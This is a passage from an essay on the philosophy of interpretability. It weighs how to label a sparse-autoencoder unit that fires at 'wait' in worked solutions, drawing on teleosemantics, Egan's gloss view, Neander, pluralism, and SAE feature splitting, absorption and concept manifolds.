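The signal is more reliable under a minimal description and more valuable, when correct, under a deeper one, and both facts help explain why the mechanism spread.

Indeterminacy in this sense has limits. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls the set of contents that a theory does not rule out an "indeterminacy profile". The frog's profile excludes "pellet", because the presence of pellets never helped frogs to survive. Bergman proposes judging indeterminate theories by the same standards as any others. They should account for the contents that people actually attribute, and those contents should allow for error, make sense of the resulting behaviour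 and specify what the signal indicates. He argues that an indeterminate form of teleosemantics can meet both requirements.

We can allow for error by borrowing a common treatment of vague words. We call activity correct if it is correct on every content in the profile, and an error if it is wrong on every one.

| Activity of the "wait" unit | If it represents the word | If it represents a wrong result | Verdict |
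|---|---|---|---|
| At "Wait", after a wrong step in a solution | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| At "Wait", after a correct step in a solution | Correct | Error | Undecided |
| At "weight", in a text about fitness with no results | Error | Error | Error |

A developer who wants to use the unit to find mistakes mainly needs to know how often the last result is wrong when the unit is active. Researchers can measure that without deciding what the unit represents, even if the developer thinks the undecided cases are the important ones.

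A more serious objection is that philosophers may disagree for other reasons, either because they rely on intuitions about frogs or because they want content to explain different things. Schulte's proposal to compare contents with the needs of biological explanation might then produce an answer where intuition has not. Bergman has also given up a comparison he made in 2021 to support his argument, between the frog's signal and vague words such as "bald", which are meaningful although they seem to have no exact boundary. By 2024 he had concluded that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon. The argument from disagreement doesn't depend on the comparison, but it has lost its most familiar precedent.

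Bergman argues that his view does not make human beliefs indeterminate, because even simple versions of teleosemantics give determinate contents to states that take part in inferences. If he is right, a feature that a network combines with many others in several kinds of calculation might have a more determinate content than one that triggers a single response.

### Treating the label as a gloss

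The philosopher Frances Egan denies that content belongs in the scientific explanation. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her view to argue against it. Egan thinks three things are enough to explain how a brain performs a task: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps by which it computes it, and what its states correlate with in normal surroundings. She calls content a "gloss" that connects the explanation with what readers already care about. A neuroscientist might describe a cell as representing faces, although its activity also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, the neuroscientist chooses "face" to make clear that the research is about recognising faces.

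This view is particularly attractive for artificial networks, because researchers can read the function from the weights. Once they have listed the "wait" unit's weights, the texts that activate it and its effects on later layers, adding the label "the last result is wrong" would not change any prediction. The two labels would then be compatible, one suited to a study of how models process words and the other to a study of how they correct arithmetic.

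Neander (2015), in *Why I’m not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that a position of this kind is unstable. (Her target is a general view based partly on Egan's, and she does not claim to reproduce Egan's exactly.) A content pragmatist holds that content is not real but that attributing it is useful, depending on the researchers' aims. Neander makes two objections:

- **Aims have contents.** An aim to explain vision is about vision. The pragmatist therefore relies on states with real content and has to explain how those states get it.
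- **Lasting usefulness suggests reality.** If science will eventually manage without content, the pragmatist is an eliminativist (someone who thinks science should stop using the notion) who is prepared to wait. If content will always be needed in good explanations, it is hard to see why it isn't real.

The first objection is a minor problem for a pragmatist about network features, who can accept that researchers' aims have real contents. Neander agrees that one can consistently hold both views, although this leaves human thought unexplained. The second objection is harder to answer. A pragmatist could say that labels only abbreviate facts about activity and effects, and that an abbreviation can remain useful forever without naming anything further.

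Neander also doubts that different aims justify assigning competing contents. In her example, a toad has cells that respond to worm-like movement. An ecologist can describe the toad as hunting prey, and a biologist can mention food when explaining its survival, without claiming that the toad represents anything as prey or food. Only someone explaining how the toad sees needs to say what it represents, and she thinks "worm-like" is the right content for that purpose. By the same reasoning, we can say that training preserved the later layers' response because results before "wait" were often wrong, without making "wrong" part of the unit's content.

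She allows, however, that one state can have several contents that don't compete. The toad's cells help it recognise, locate and turn towards a moving thing, so their activity could mean both "something worm-like over there" and "turn that way". The "wait" unit might similarly mean both "here is the word 'wait'" and "rely less on the last result". These contents would cover both what activates the unit and what it does. Only the first describes anything, so activity at "wait" would be accurate even after a correct step.

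Heemskerk replies to Egan differently. He accepts her two conditions for content to be part of an explanation. First, scientists must use the content to distinguish the states they study, in such a way that changing it would make a difference to the system. Second, the content must be determined by some natural relation rather than by the scientists' convenience. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both.

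Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers. Of these, 25 measured its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 measured its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that a cell's response depends on a weighted sum,

$$
a\cdot x=a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_{50}x_{50}
$$

where *x* is the face and *a* is a list of 50 weights for that cell. Some cells have their large weights mainly on the shape numbers and others mainly on the appearance numbers. Heemskerk points out that both types compute the same function, a weighted sum, so Chang and Tsao must distinguish them by what the numbers measure, which is content.

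Egan could answer that sums with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk considers this reply and says that no mathematical principle determines the weights, only the cells' observed responses to properties of faces. His argument is weaker for SAE units, which also all compute weighted sums, because researchers can tell them apart by their weights before anyone knows what they respond to.

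Even so, the weights don't explain why a unit helps the network succeed. To explain that, we have to mention something the unit correlates with, which Egan's account allows. Heemskerk replies that a state correlates with countless things, most of them irrelevant. The relevant ones are those earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. This restriction comes from the system, so it could supply the natural relation that Egan asks for.

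It also leads to modest labels. Heemskerk concludes that the macaque cells represent shape, in Chang and Tsao's technical sense, and that calling them representations of faces is a gloss. Chang and Tsao did not give "face" a technical definition, and nothing indicates that the cells encode it. "Reconsidering" would also be a gloss until researchers defined it precisely enough to vary it separately and gave evidence, beyond a successful probe, that later layers decode it. The macaque study lacks such evidence too. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from the cells' activity, but whether the brain decodes them in the same way is still only a hypothesis.

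### Several decompositions of the same activity

Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up differently and serve different aims. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by ion channels opening and closing, and neither description is the only real one. Williams and colleagues criticise interpretability researchers for often assuming that a network has "One True Decomposition" into features.

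Part of their case is feature splitting. Researchers find fewer, broader units or more, narrower ones depending on choices such as the size of the SAE, and they have no principled way to decide which set is right. For example, a small SAE might have one unit for phrases that mark a change of mind, while a larger one has separate units for "Wait" at the start of a sentence, "hold on" and "actually", and both sets of labels could be accurate.

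The larger SAE might instead keep the general unit as well as the one for "Wait", but with the general unit silent at "Wait". Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific unit has taken over part of the general one's work. The SAE's training objective explains why it happens. Suppose the model's activations contain a direction *g* at every phrase that marks a change of mind, and also a direction *s* when the phrase is "Wait". Both have length one and they are at right angles, so the activation is *g* at "hold on" and *g* + *s* at "Wait". The SAE can describe this in two ways:

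| Directions of the two units | Activity at "hold on" | Activity at "Wait" | Sum at "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* and *s* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| *g* and (*g* + *s*)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training penalises the sum of the activities, so it favours the second as long as *s* rarely occurs without *g*. A researcher who tested the general unit would find that it missed "Wait", the most typical phrase, which would lower its recall. The model's own activations would still contain *g* there. When a unit is unexpectedly inactive, the cause may therefore be the SAE, and researchers can check by using a probe to look for the direction in the model's activations.

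SAEs with the same size and training data can also differ if they start from different random weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this instability can arise because models arrange many concepts along curves or surfaces rather than along separate directions. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

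A simplified calculation shows how such an arrangement leads to different labels. Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius one, and give an SAE four units whose directions are 90 degrees apart. If each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the day, or zero where the cosine is negative, the four units reconstruct every day exactly. They do so wherever the first direction points. A second SAE could have all four directions turned by 45 degrees:

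| | Days on which the four units are most active | Average sum of activities |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE | Monday; Wednesday; Thursday and Friday equally; Saturday | 1.27 |
| Second SAE | Tuesday; Thursday; Friday; Sunday | 1.28 |

The penalty is almost the same for both SAEs, so training from a random start could easily produce either. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples in the first SAE would report a Monday feature, although that unit is also active on Sunday and Tuesday. No unit in the second SAE is most active on Monday, and the two SAEs have only the circle in common.

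The number of units that a researcher lets an SAE use at once can also affect how specific each unit appears to be. Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs with 512 units on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces. When an SAE used about four units per input, a small group of units captured each shape well. With fewer, the SAE divided the shapes among unrelated groups of units, and with many more, redundant units were active together and became less specific.

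These findings support pluralism only indirectly, because they concern which vehicles to pick out, while the dispute over the "wait" unit concerns the content of a vehicle already picked out. Bhalla and colleagues also draw a different lesson. They want interpretability research to treat shapes such as the circle as its basic units, which suggests that the competing SAEs are partial views of one underlying structure. If so, the instability is a reason to look for a better decomposition. A pluralist can accept the circle as the best description for many purposes and still prefer single directions for others.

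Pluralism also risks letting researchers defend almost any label by choosing an aim after they have seen it. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Applying this standard to labels could prevent the problem if researchers stated their aim first. If they wanted to reduce arithmetic mistakes, for example, they could test whether weakening the unit after correct steps and strengthening it after wrong ones improves the model's answers. If it did, "the last result is wrong" would be a useful label for that purpose, even if "the word 'wait' in a worked solution" remained better for predicting when the unit is active.

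### What to write beside the unit

The four responses lead to different entries, with two for Morgan's canon because its versions disagree.

| Response | Entry for the "wait" unit |
|---|---|
| Conservative canon | The word "wait" in a worked solution |
| Restraining canon | The word "wait" in a worked solution; anything deeper undecided |
| Indeterminacy | The word "wait" in a worked solution or an error in the last result, with no fact to decide between them |
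| Gloss | "Doubt", as a convenient name for a unit with the listed weights, triggers and effects |
| Pluralism | For predicting activity, the word "wait" in a worked solution; for correcting answers, a sign that the last result is wrong |

None of these entries tells a reader how much testing is behind it. People who disagree about content could still agree on a longer entry that gives the depth of the label and the tests it has passed. With invented results, it might look like this:

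- **Unit:** Number 4,127 of 16,384, at layer 20. Two SAEs with other random starts have a similar unit, and a larger SAE splits it in two.
- **Depth:** An input pattern, with a known effect on later layers.
- **Input tests passed:** The unit is active at "wait" in worked solutions, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 91% on new texts. It is silent in word problems about waiting and at corrections without the word.
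- **Use tests passed:** Ablation makes the model keep its last result more often, even when researchers prevent it from writing "wait". Removing random directions has no such effect.
- **Deeper label not established:** "The last result is wrong" would explain why the effect is useful, but the result was correct at 40% of activations.
- **Not tested:** Other languages, and conflicts created inside the model while the text stays the same.

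The conflicts in the last line would test the process label, "the model's own reconsidering". If a monitoring display has room for only a few words, "'wait' in solutions; lowers reliance on last result" keeps the main findings about what activates the unit and what effect it has. "Reconsidering" is shorter, but it would wrongly lead readers to expect the unit to activate at corrections without the word "wait".
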